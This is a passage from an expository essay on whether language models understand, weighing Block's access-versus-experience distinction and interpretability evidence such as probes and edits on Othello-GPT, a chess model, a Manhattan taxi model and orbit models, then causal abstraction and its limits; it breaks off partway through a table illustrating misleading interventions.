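People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagines a patient with *superblindsight* who learns to prompt himself, so that he simply knows when there is an X in the blind area. He could then use the visual information in reasoning, though he would have no experience of seeing the X. In the opposite case, a man deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. Block thinks the man experienced the noise all along but only gained access to it at noon.

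Block drew the distinction to expose a fallacy. Some epileptics keep walking or playing the piano during a seizure, but only mechanically, and the philosopher John Searle inferred that consciousness makes behaviour flexible and creative. Block objected that these patients have lost access as well as experience, and that the loss of access alone might explain the inflexibility. Concluding that a language model has experiences because information is widely available inside it is a similar fallacy.

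The flexible use of an internal model overlaps a good deal with access consciousness, because both involve making the same content available for several purposes. Evidence for one is therefore often evidence for the other, but it doesn't settle whether a system has experiences unless access and experience are more closely connected than Block thinks. Some philosophers believe they are. Clark, in *Access and Qualia*, describes a kind of case in which the facts about access make it inconceivable that experience is absent. Jennifer Church, in a reply to Block listed on PhilArchive, suggests that a phenomenal property may just be a property we have a special sort of access to.

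Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, claims that human understanding mostly does not depend on consciousness, and that where it does, it depends on access consciousness. If he is right, a model could understand in every way that matters to him without feeling anything. People who think meaning must be present in experience would reject his claim, and evidence about access would not change their minds.

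### The argument in five steps

The case for looking inside a model runs as follows:

1. The same conversation can come from a system that understands and from one that does not.
2. The two systems differ inside. The one that understands represents the matter at hand and can put one representation to many uses.
3. Interpretability methods can detect this difference.
4. Some language models have the internal organisation that step 2 describes.
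5. So there is evidence of understanding that conversation could not give.

Step 1 holds on all four accounts. Block's lookup-table machine shows that a system could in principle converse without understanding, and Anthropic's work may offer a practical example. When researchers stopped Claude from using a particular set of internal representations, it still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

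Step 2 relies on the account of understanding as the flexible use of an internal model. With some rewording, it would also work for the account of understanding as grasping a principle, where the contrast would be between a compact general procedure and a store of memorised cases. It fails if understanding requires reference, because in the gauge example two systems could be the same inside and still differ in reference. If understanding requires conscious experience, the step needs a further premise that flexible use brings experience. Searle's argument would supply that premise, and Block's objection is directed against it.

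Step 3 relies on the same account as step 2, since a method can only detect a sign that someone has specified. Researchers can specify what it would mean for a model to represent a board and use that representation, but they have no agreed way to specify an activation pattern that amounts to experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that Anthropic's results do not demonstrate whether Claude has subjective experiences.

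Step 4 is an empirical claim that researchers have to establish separately for each model and kind of task. The conclusion in step 5 holds only for the account of understanding used in step 2. Someone who reads "understanding" in the conclusion as conscious grasp, or as reference to real ice, has changed the word's meaning partway through the argument.

### Several mechanisms in one model

The argument assumes two separate systems, one that understands and one that does not, but Beckmann and Queloz describe a real language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. For example, when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at about 92, others work out that it ends in 5 or in 95, and the model combines these results to get 95.

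Good and bad mechanisms can also compete within a model. Researchers found a circuit, a small group of cooperating components, that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly. Other mechanisms respond to the content and can override it. As a result, models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions".

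Jack Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by measuring how much a small change to each weight raises the model's average error over many inputs. Weights that serve many inputs have a large effect on this average, while those that store a particular passage have little. When the researchers removed components with little effect, the model largely lost its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but mostly kept its logical reasoning.

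Steps 2 and 4 therefore apply better to a model's performance of a particular task than to the model as a whole. Even for a single task, finding a good circuit somewhere in the network is not enough, because a shallower mechanism might have produced a given answer. Beckmann and Queloz note that people rely on shortcuts too, but argue that people can override them and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. They think language models lack the drive to do this and so deserve less trust, even where they do understand.

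### How far a test result should move the odds

A test distinguishes two hypotheses only if they give its result different probabilities. If the two hypotheses are that a system understands and that it fluently imitates, then

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that an understander passes ÷ chance that an imitator passes).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The table applies it to a researcher who starts at even odds. All the pass rates are invented.

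| Result | Chance for an understander | Chance for an imitator | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a conversation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fails a conversation | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Passes an internal test | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.00 | 86% |
| Fails an internal test | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 31% |

Nearly all understanders and imitators pass the conversation test, so a researcher learns almost nothing from a pass. A pass on the internal test is far more informative because few imitators achieve it, even though the test misses two understanders in five. At these rates, it would take passes in about 33 independent conversations to shift the odds as much as one pass on the internal test. But real conversations are not independent, since whatever let an imitator pass one will probably let it pass the next. The conclusion also depends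 on the starting probability of understanding, and a sceptic who begins at 5% should reach only 24% after a pass on the internal test.

People mostly disagree about the imitator's chance of passing. For conversation, someone who doubts that shallow tricks could be good enough might put it at 20%, and a pass would then raise the probability of understanding from 50% to 83%. This view gets some support from the fact that Block's table couldn't feasibly be built. But real systems have passed language tests by shallow means. BERT came close to human scores at choosing which of two statements fits an argument, but fell to chance once researchers removed giveaway words such as "not".

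Untrained networks are a useful check on internal tests, because they understand nothing on any of the four accounts. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Thomas Heap and colleagues, who applied a popular tool for finding features to transformers with random weights and still obtained features that people could interpret. Li and colleagues similarly found faint traces of the board's layout when they ran part of their analysis on random transformations of the moves. Many imitators may therefore pass a test that looks only for interpretable structure. If half of them passed, a pass would raise a 50% probability of understanding only to 55%. If every system passed, the likelihood ratio would be one, so a pass would provide no evidence. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, makes an extreme version of this complaint about Anthropic's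 2026 work, calling its measure "unfalsifiable" as a way to track consciousness. The experiment with the altered board is harder to pass by accident, since a random network would not respond to the change with moves that are legal in the new position.

The imitator's pass rate also depends on what counts as an imitator. Later work found that Othello-GPT relies partly on many local rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbours are occupied. Someone who counts any large collection of such rules as an imitator will expect imitators to pass tests for a board representation quite often. If understanding requires reference, a system without reference could have exactly the same activations as a system with it, so the ratio is again one.

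A model that understands might also fail the test, because researchers can look for the wrong thing. Li and colleagues used the simplest kind of probe, a classifier that reads a property off activations, to look for black and white discs, and it made many errors. Nanda and colleagues later used equally simple probes to look for "mine" and "yours" instead, relative to the player whose turn it was, and found that the model had been tracking the board.

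## Finding a representation and showing that the model uses it

A probe can predict the board state from Othello-GPT's activations, which shows that they contain information about the board. The model might still not use that information to choose a move. Machine-learning papers often call any activation a representation, but an activation that the model never uses would be poor evidence of understanding.

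### Three conditions on a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word as philosophers of cognitive science do, for a state that helps to explain what a system does. If the system had not represented the property, it would have failed at its task. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property under three conditions:

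1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

A probe can test the information condition. Suppose that half the sentences in a test set put Mia's ice in the sun and half put it in a freezer. Before anyone looks at the activations, the uncertainty about each sentence is one bit. The information in the activations is the part of this uncertainty that they remove:

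information = uncertainty before − uncertainty after ≥ uncertainty before − the probe's average penalty

If a probe has an average penalty of 0.1 bits on new sentences, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits, and a better probe might extract more.

To test for use, a researcher reduces the information in the activation, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether the output gets worse. Both parts of the edit are difficult. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, so Harding requires the edit to make every plausible probe less certain. She suggests that a plausible probe should be accurate, small and linear (computing only weighted sums). An activation also encodes many properties, so removing one may disturb the others. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes earlier studies in which some edits left the property recoverable and others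 may have worked mostly by damaging related properties.

The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain failures. In one of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a corresponding test, in which researchers change the activation so that a probe predicts the correct label, then check whether the model's output improves.

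Philosophers disagree about this condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that the idea of an error needs something beyond correlation, such as a task or a restriction on which formats the system can use. Harding offers her conditions as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

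### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

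| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on random labels as on real grammatical ones, so its high score is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. When the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a similar probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

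*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which it is misleading. A new probing method scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look the least selective, although another test had suggested the opposite. The score may partly reflect the model's activations rather than what the probe learned by itself, because the random labels still depend on word identity and are easier to learn from activations that preserve it.

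Even a highly selective probe tests only whether information is present in a model's activations, not whether the model uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a version of Othello-GPT with one layer and one attention head that found legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read board states from its activations, but the model did not use that information to choose its moves, while a version with four layers did.

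### Editing Othello-GPT's board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether the original eight-layer Othello-GPT held information about the board and whether it used that information. They generated 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random. Each game was a list of moves, and each move was written as a token naming one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc.

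On new games, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy still had an error rate of 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's results are a reason for caution, since a probe with a hidden layer can compute much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. But if the probe had computed the board from the moves, it should have done better on the untrained network too.

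To edit the board, they chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and calculated which change to the activation would make the probe report black. They then shifted the activation in small steps:

*x′* = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *L* is the probe's penalty for failing to report the altered board, and α is the step size. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use unedited activations from earlier positions and can restore the old colour. Repeating the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards worked best.

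If *N* moves were legal on the altered board, the researchers took the model's top *N* moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test cases, the model averaged 2.68 errors per case without an edit and 0.12 with one. Each illegal move in the top *N* displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the edited model made about one wrong choice every 17 cases.

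Another 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the average number of errors in these cases fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have passed through such a board, so a model that had only stored games would have nothing to retrieve, while one that computes moves from a record of the board could continue as usual. These cases are therefore the best evidence that the model uses its record, although the results may also fit other explanations of what the edited state is.

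### A linear code for the same board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model. Probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes for "black", "white" and "empty".

The choice of labels matters because the players take turns. If the model marks the current player's discs by adding a vector *v* to the residual stream, and the opponent's by adding −*v*, then a black disc adds *v* on Black's turns and −*v* on White's. These cancel out over a game, so no single direction marks black discs. A probe with a hidden layer can correct for this by computing whose turn it is.

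Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by adding a multiple of the right direction at each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which was about as good as the earlier method. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

The model appears to rely less on its internal board late in the game. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right list of moves at an earlier layer than the one where its internal board became fully accurate, and this happened more often as the game went on. Edits to the internal board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use the board and simpler rules together.

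### Chess games between people

Games of random Othello moves are very unlike human writing. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) used 16 million chess games that people had played on the website Lichess to train a model with 50 million weights to predict each game record one character at a time. The model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. By the tenth turn, each game in a sample of 100 differed from every game in the training data.

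Linear probes identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network. Karvonen then found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the residual stream. He left the game record unchanged, so the input still implied the piece was there. The share of the model's moves that would be legal without the piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edit also made other pawns less distinct in the model's representation of the board, an example of the side effects that make interventions hard to interpret.

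The chess model also estimated the players' skill, which the moves don't record. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen also computed a vector representing skill and added it to the model's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. He suggests that a random opening resembles weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) denied that a model's text is grounded in a model of the reader's mind. Playing strength is a much simpler property, and it belongs to the people who produced the text rather than to a reader, but the model does represent it and its output depends on it.

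### Evidence from larger models

The Othello and chess networks are tiny by current standards, and each learned a single game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They report that the models recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and learned similar features. This makes it less likely that the Othello-GPT result was a fluke, but the evidence is still limited to Othello.

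Ordinary language has no equivalent of a game board whose correct state is known, so researchers usually test one kind of information at a time. Some of the best evidence is about grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes experiments that changed how BERT encoded the boundaries of relative clauses, and concludes that BERT uses those boundaries to match verbs with their subjects. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), researchers have used similar interventions to find representations of facts.

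*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites geographical coordinates as another kind of structure that transformers encode, but it describes the models as often reactive rather than truly predictive and cites failures to track changing situations. In 2026, Anthropic extended the search for representations to a commercial chatbot, Claude, using a tool called the J-lens to read words from its activations. However, researchers have not checked any large model's representation of everyday situations as completely as they checked Othello-GPT's representation of the board's 64 squares.

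### The taxi model's street map

A model can also predict well without having an accurate record of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported such a case in transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as N, NW and E. The most accurate model chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

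Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map that the model's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and matched each route to real streets where possible, adding a false street only when nothing else fitted. The map contained streets with physically impossible orientations. To show that a few errors could not explain this result, they also added errors to correct routes and mapped those. When they forced the taxi away from its destination on three-quarters of its moves, the model's routes got much worse. They concluded that the model was far from having learned the city's real streets.

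The reconstructed map came from the model's output alone. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's activations and found a much more accurate map. They made a vector for each intersection by averaging the activations there and subtracting the overall average. For 99.6% of intersections, these vectors identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time.

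To test whether the model uses the representation, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the vector for the taxi's real position and added the vector for a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 200 test scenes, the model chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when they used vectors for random intersections, and never without an edit. The model also represents streets. When they inserted an intersection's vector and then supplied a move, the vector for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets. A separate part of the activations encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

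Beckmann and colleagues then looked for the cause of the bad routes. The model has to fit 4,516 intersection vectors into a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, so the vectors overlap, which is known as superposition. Its training rides started nine moves from the destination, but the test trips typically started 32 moves away. On long trips, the signal for the true position could weaken while noise grew, and the vector for a different intersection sometimes became the strongest. The model might then make a move that was legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's real position. When the researchers kept reinforcing the signal for the true position, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

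The taxi model therefore meets Harding's misrepresentation condition. An activation can represent the wrong intersection, the model uses that wrong location to choose its route, and correcting the activation improves the route. This also weakens the argument that bad routes must come from a bad internal map.

Vafa and colleagues were still right that the model navigates unreliably. The repair raised success in a test with forced detours only from 63.1% to 71.9%. Models trained on shortest routes, or on noisy versions of them, seem to have much worse maps, since their vectors reliably identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively. On the account of understanding as having an internal model and using it flexibly, the model trained on random walks has a good internal model but uses it reliably only on trips like those in its training. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study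 by Lepori and others that found that language models can similarly learn a representation from a prompt and then fail to use it.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer they trained on planetary orbits had found a unifying principle, Newton's law of gravity. The model predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then studied how it extrapolated from a small amount of information about forces. If the model had an internal version of Newton's law, its predictions should have followed that law. They ran symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the data, on the predicted forces and got a law that made no physical sense.

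Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace this failure to the design of the model. Its input divided a range of 100 astronomical units into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide and represented by its own token. Each token's vector started out random, so the vectors of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Training on 20 billion tokens only partly fixed this. The best linear reading of the vectors matched the true coordinates with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit, and circular orbits came out as fuzzy clouds. Gravity's strength depends on distance, so a model that represents distances poorly can hardly calculate it.

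Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the model could see. Under Newton's laws, the next position depends on only the last two if the time step is short:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*) Δ*t*² / |**r**(*t*)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Given a long history, the model fitted an ellipse to all the past positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler described orbits. The researchers report that when they restricted it to the recent past, it developed representations of Newtonian forces.

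Both models predict orbits from an internal model of some kind, but only the one that represents forces comes close to understanding the principle behind the orbits. The result does not show that ordinary language models would find such a principle unaided, because Liu and colleagues gave their model a hint about the form of the law by letting it use only the recent past.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

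According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of narrow rules. The paper assigns rules to individual neurons, which are entries in the longer list of numbers inside an MLP block. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly supports the answers "5", "005" and "05", and the paper labels it partly as a rule for results from 4 to 6.

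Narrow rules can produce exact answers when enough of them overlap. Suppose that, for 47 + 18, one neuron adds two points to the score of every answer from 60 to 69 and another adds two points to every answer that ends in 5. The answer 65 gets four points and no other number gets more than two, although neither neuron computes the sum. Claude 3.5 uses a similar method for 36 + 59, combining a rough estimate with the last digit. The small network that adds modulo 113 works quite differently, using a single trigonometric procedure for all 12,769 pairs of numbers.

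A rule that covers many sums is more than a stored answer, so finding that a model adds with a bag of heuristics is evidence against the claim that models only repeat their training data. The finding is still consistent with the claim that they combine shallow associations. If they do, and if understanding means grasping a principle, correct sums would show little understanding of addition.

### Internal models and collections of heuristics

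An internal model and a collection of heuristics should respond differently to a change. If a language model keeps one record of the Othello board and works out its moves from it, changing one square in the record should affect every move that depends on that square and no others. A single edit is unlikely to have such an orderly effect if separate rules connect particular past moves to particular next moves. The edits to Othello-GPT are good evidence of a shared record by this standard. The street test on the taxi model adds evidence that a record can update correctly after a new move.

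Beckmann and colleagues cite two similar conditions from philosophy. The relations between a system's internal states have to match the relations between things in the world, and the system has to use that match. They argue that the taxi model meets both conditions, because its vectors encode how streets connect intersections and its moves depend on those vectors.

A model can have both a shared record and heuristics. The local rules that researchers found in Othello-GPT help to update its board, so heuristics can build a record that the rest of the network uses. In the taxi model, intersections with the same legal moves have similar vectors. The model also has a detailed map, so this similarity doesn't show that it only groups places by the moves available there. The grouping limits the damage when the model mistakes one intersection for another, because a move that is legal at the mistaken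 intersection is often legal at the true one. When Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller version through training, it learned which moves were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. A researcher who examined it only at that early stage might have concluded that it would never learn a map.

If understanding required a perfect mental map and no heuristics, most people might not meet the standard either. A Manhattan resident who had to call out sixty turns with her eyes closed would probably lose track of the blocks, and a map drawn from her directions would contain impossible streets. Most people would say that she had lost her place, not that she had no idea of the city's layout. People's mental maps also contain mistakes. Someone who knows both Reno and San Diego may be surprised to learn that Reno is further west. People use shortcuts in arithmetic too,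 such as checking the last digit of a sum.

It might be fairer to compare how people and models recover from mistakes. The resident could open her eyes, read a street sign and correct her idea of where she was, or even of how the streets connect. The taxi model can recover from small errors using its record of recent positions. But it never receives anything like a street sign, so these tests cannot show whether it would correct a wrong map.

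## Whether an explanation of internal states is the right one

The edits to Othello-GPT show that its moves depend on an internal state that varies with the board. Researchers also want to know what such a state means and what the network computes from it, but several descriptions may fit the same experiments. The argument from internal evidence depends on finding the correct one, because a network that follows a general procedure and one that combines narrow rules can give the same answers.

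### Swapping a hidden state between inputs

Suppose a network takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. One of its hidden states might hold *a* + *b*, with later layers adding *c*, or it might hold *b* + *c*, with later layers adding *a*. The output is the same either way, so tests that check only the output cannot distinguish the two.

A researcher can distinguish them by running the network on 1, 2, 3 but replacing the hidden state with the one the network computes for 4, 2, 3:

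- If the state holds *a* + *b*, its new value is 4 + 2 = 6. Later layers add the original *c*, which is 3, and the output is 9.
- If the state holds *b* + *c*, its new value is 2 + 3 = 5, the same as before. Later layers add the original *a*, which is 1, and the output is 6.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for testing explanations with this kind of swap, called an interchange intervention. A researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network, proposes where in the network to find each of the algorithm's intermediate values, and makes the same swaps in the algorithm and the network. If the outputs always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that preserves the relevant causes and effects.

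Some choices of inputs can't distinguish between two explanations of a state. Geiger and colleagues use 4, 5, 6 as the second input in their example of the swap. If the state holds *a* + *b*, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, but if it holds *b* + *c*, the output should be 1 + 11, which is also 12. The two predictions differ by (*a′* − *a*) − (*c′* − *c*), where the primes mark the second input. Tests in which *a* and *c* always changed by the same amount would therefore never distinguish between the two explanations. The full method avoids this by requiring agreement for every pair of inputs.

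Real networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the percentage of swaps on which the two agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gave the right output for all four of its possible inputs but agreed with the algorithm on only 81.25% of swaps. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score below 100% as a measure of how closely the algorithm approximates the network.

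Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a version of BERT they trained to judge how two sentences are logically related, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The model was right 88% of the time, and its internal states partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler network, which was right 46% of the time, showed no such structure.

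### Concepts as directions

To swap the state that holds *a* + *b*, a researcher has to know which part of the activation to change. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. In the simplest case, each concept has its own direction. If one direction encodes the temperature of Mia's ice, a researcher can move the activation along it without changing anything the network encodes at right angles to it.

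The usual search method, distributed alignment search, relies on this hypothesis. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method. Training rotates the axes of the activation space until swapping the values on a few of the new axes changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping between network and algorithm to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network, under five assumptions:

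1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to line up with the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if an activation identifies the input, an unrestricted mapping can contain both the answer the algorithm would give after a swap and an activation that makes the network output that answer. The mapping then supplies the algorithm's answers, much as the list of conversations supplied all the replies in Block's machine.

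Sutter and colleagues also tried this on Pythia, a family of language models. These experiments went beyond the theorem because some of the models could not do the task. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But the algorithm fitted models of every size when the mapping was flexible and non-linear, with 100% accuracy even for models with random weights.

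Random networks pass too, so a perfect score under such a mapping is no evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm. Linear mappings were more informative, because they came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

The flexible mappings also had a detectable weakness. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in their training data. They had probably learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the model's state.

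These results seem to favour linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. Their linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that the mappings had learned part of the task. Hewitt and Liang had found a similar problem with probes. A linear search would also miss anything a network encodes nonlinearly.

Researchers disagree about how often that happens. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a large pretrained language model using a non-linear representation of a variable in an algorithm, but Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Both papers discuss work by Joshua Engels and others on features that take more than one direction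 to represent. Sutter and colleagues count this work as evidence against linearity, while *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* calls such features linear but multi-dimensional.

### Many explanations for one network

Researchers who look for *the* algorithm inside a network assume that only one fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check each input for being 1 while the other is 0.

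Méloux and colleagues first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. They then started from two candidate algorithms, searched for places in the network that matched them under every swap, and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

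When the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Two 2026 papers describe this problem in general terms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that more than one mapping can connect the same network and algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes that perfect agreement under interventions does not reveal where a network represents each variable.

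Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four gates. A network that has to do many things, as a language model does, may have less spare capacity for alternative circuits. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

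One pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to predict what a network will do and help people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This reply is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a model's errors, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a model understands, if the answer depends on which process produced its output.

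But researchers may not need a unique explanation if all those that fit the results agree on the point at issue. If every explanation of why a model predicts "melted" includes a state that varies with the ice's temperature and affects the prediction, it matters little which units hold that state. If some explanations include only a record of the words "ice" and "sun", the experiment has not distinguished understanding from imitation. XOR is an unusually hard case for ruling out rival explanations because it has only four inputs. Li and colleagues tested Othello-GPT on 2,000 edited boards, and a rival explanation would have to predict the legal moves on all of them.

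### Readable features in untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each of a language model's activations by adding up a few vectors from a long list. They treat each vector as a feature and look at the texts in which it is active. Many features are easy to describe, but the model may not have learned the concepts in the descriptions.

Beckmann and Queloz cited a challenge to this inference. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. They had another language model describe each feature, then use its description to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated the feature. They scored each feature's readability by how often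 these judgments were right.

In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. The gap was wider for small models than for large ones. As a control, the researchers also gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent vector. The scores fell nearly to chance.

A model with random weights still maps the token "ice" to the same starting vector every time, and its layers may preserve much of that vector. A feature that is active only for "ice" would then be easy to describe, even though the model has learned nothing about ice. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks might preserve or even amplify structure in the text, but they do not establish the cause.

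One clear difference was that features in later layers of the trained models were active for a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models remained tied to one token or a few. The number of different tokens is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is, but it suggests a better test than readability. A feature that was active for "ice", "frost" and a description of a frozen pond that uses neither word would be harder to explain without learning. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet easily passes this test, since it responded to pictures as well as text.

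### Interventions that create their own effect

Causal evidence is usually better than readable descriptions. However, an intervention can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a network that simply outputs its input *x*. It has three hidden units:

| Unit | Normal value | Weight on the output |
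|---|---|---|
| A | *x* | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | *x* | 1 |

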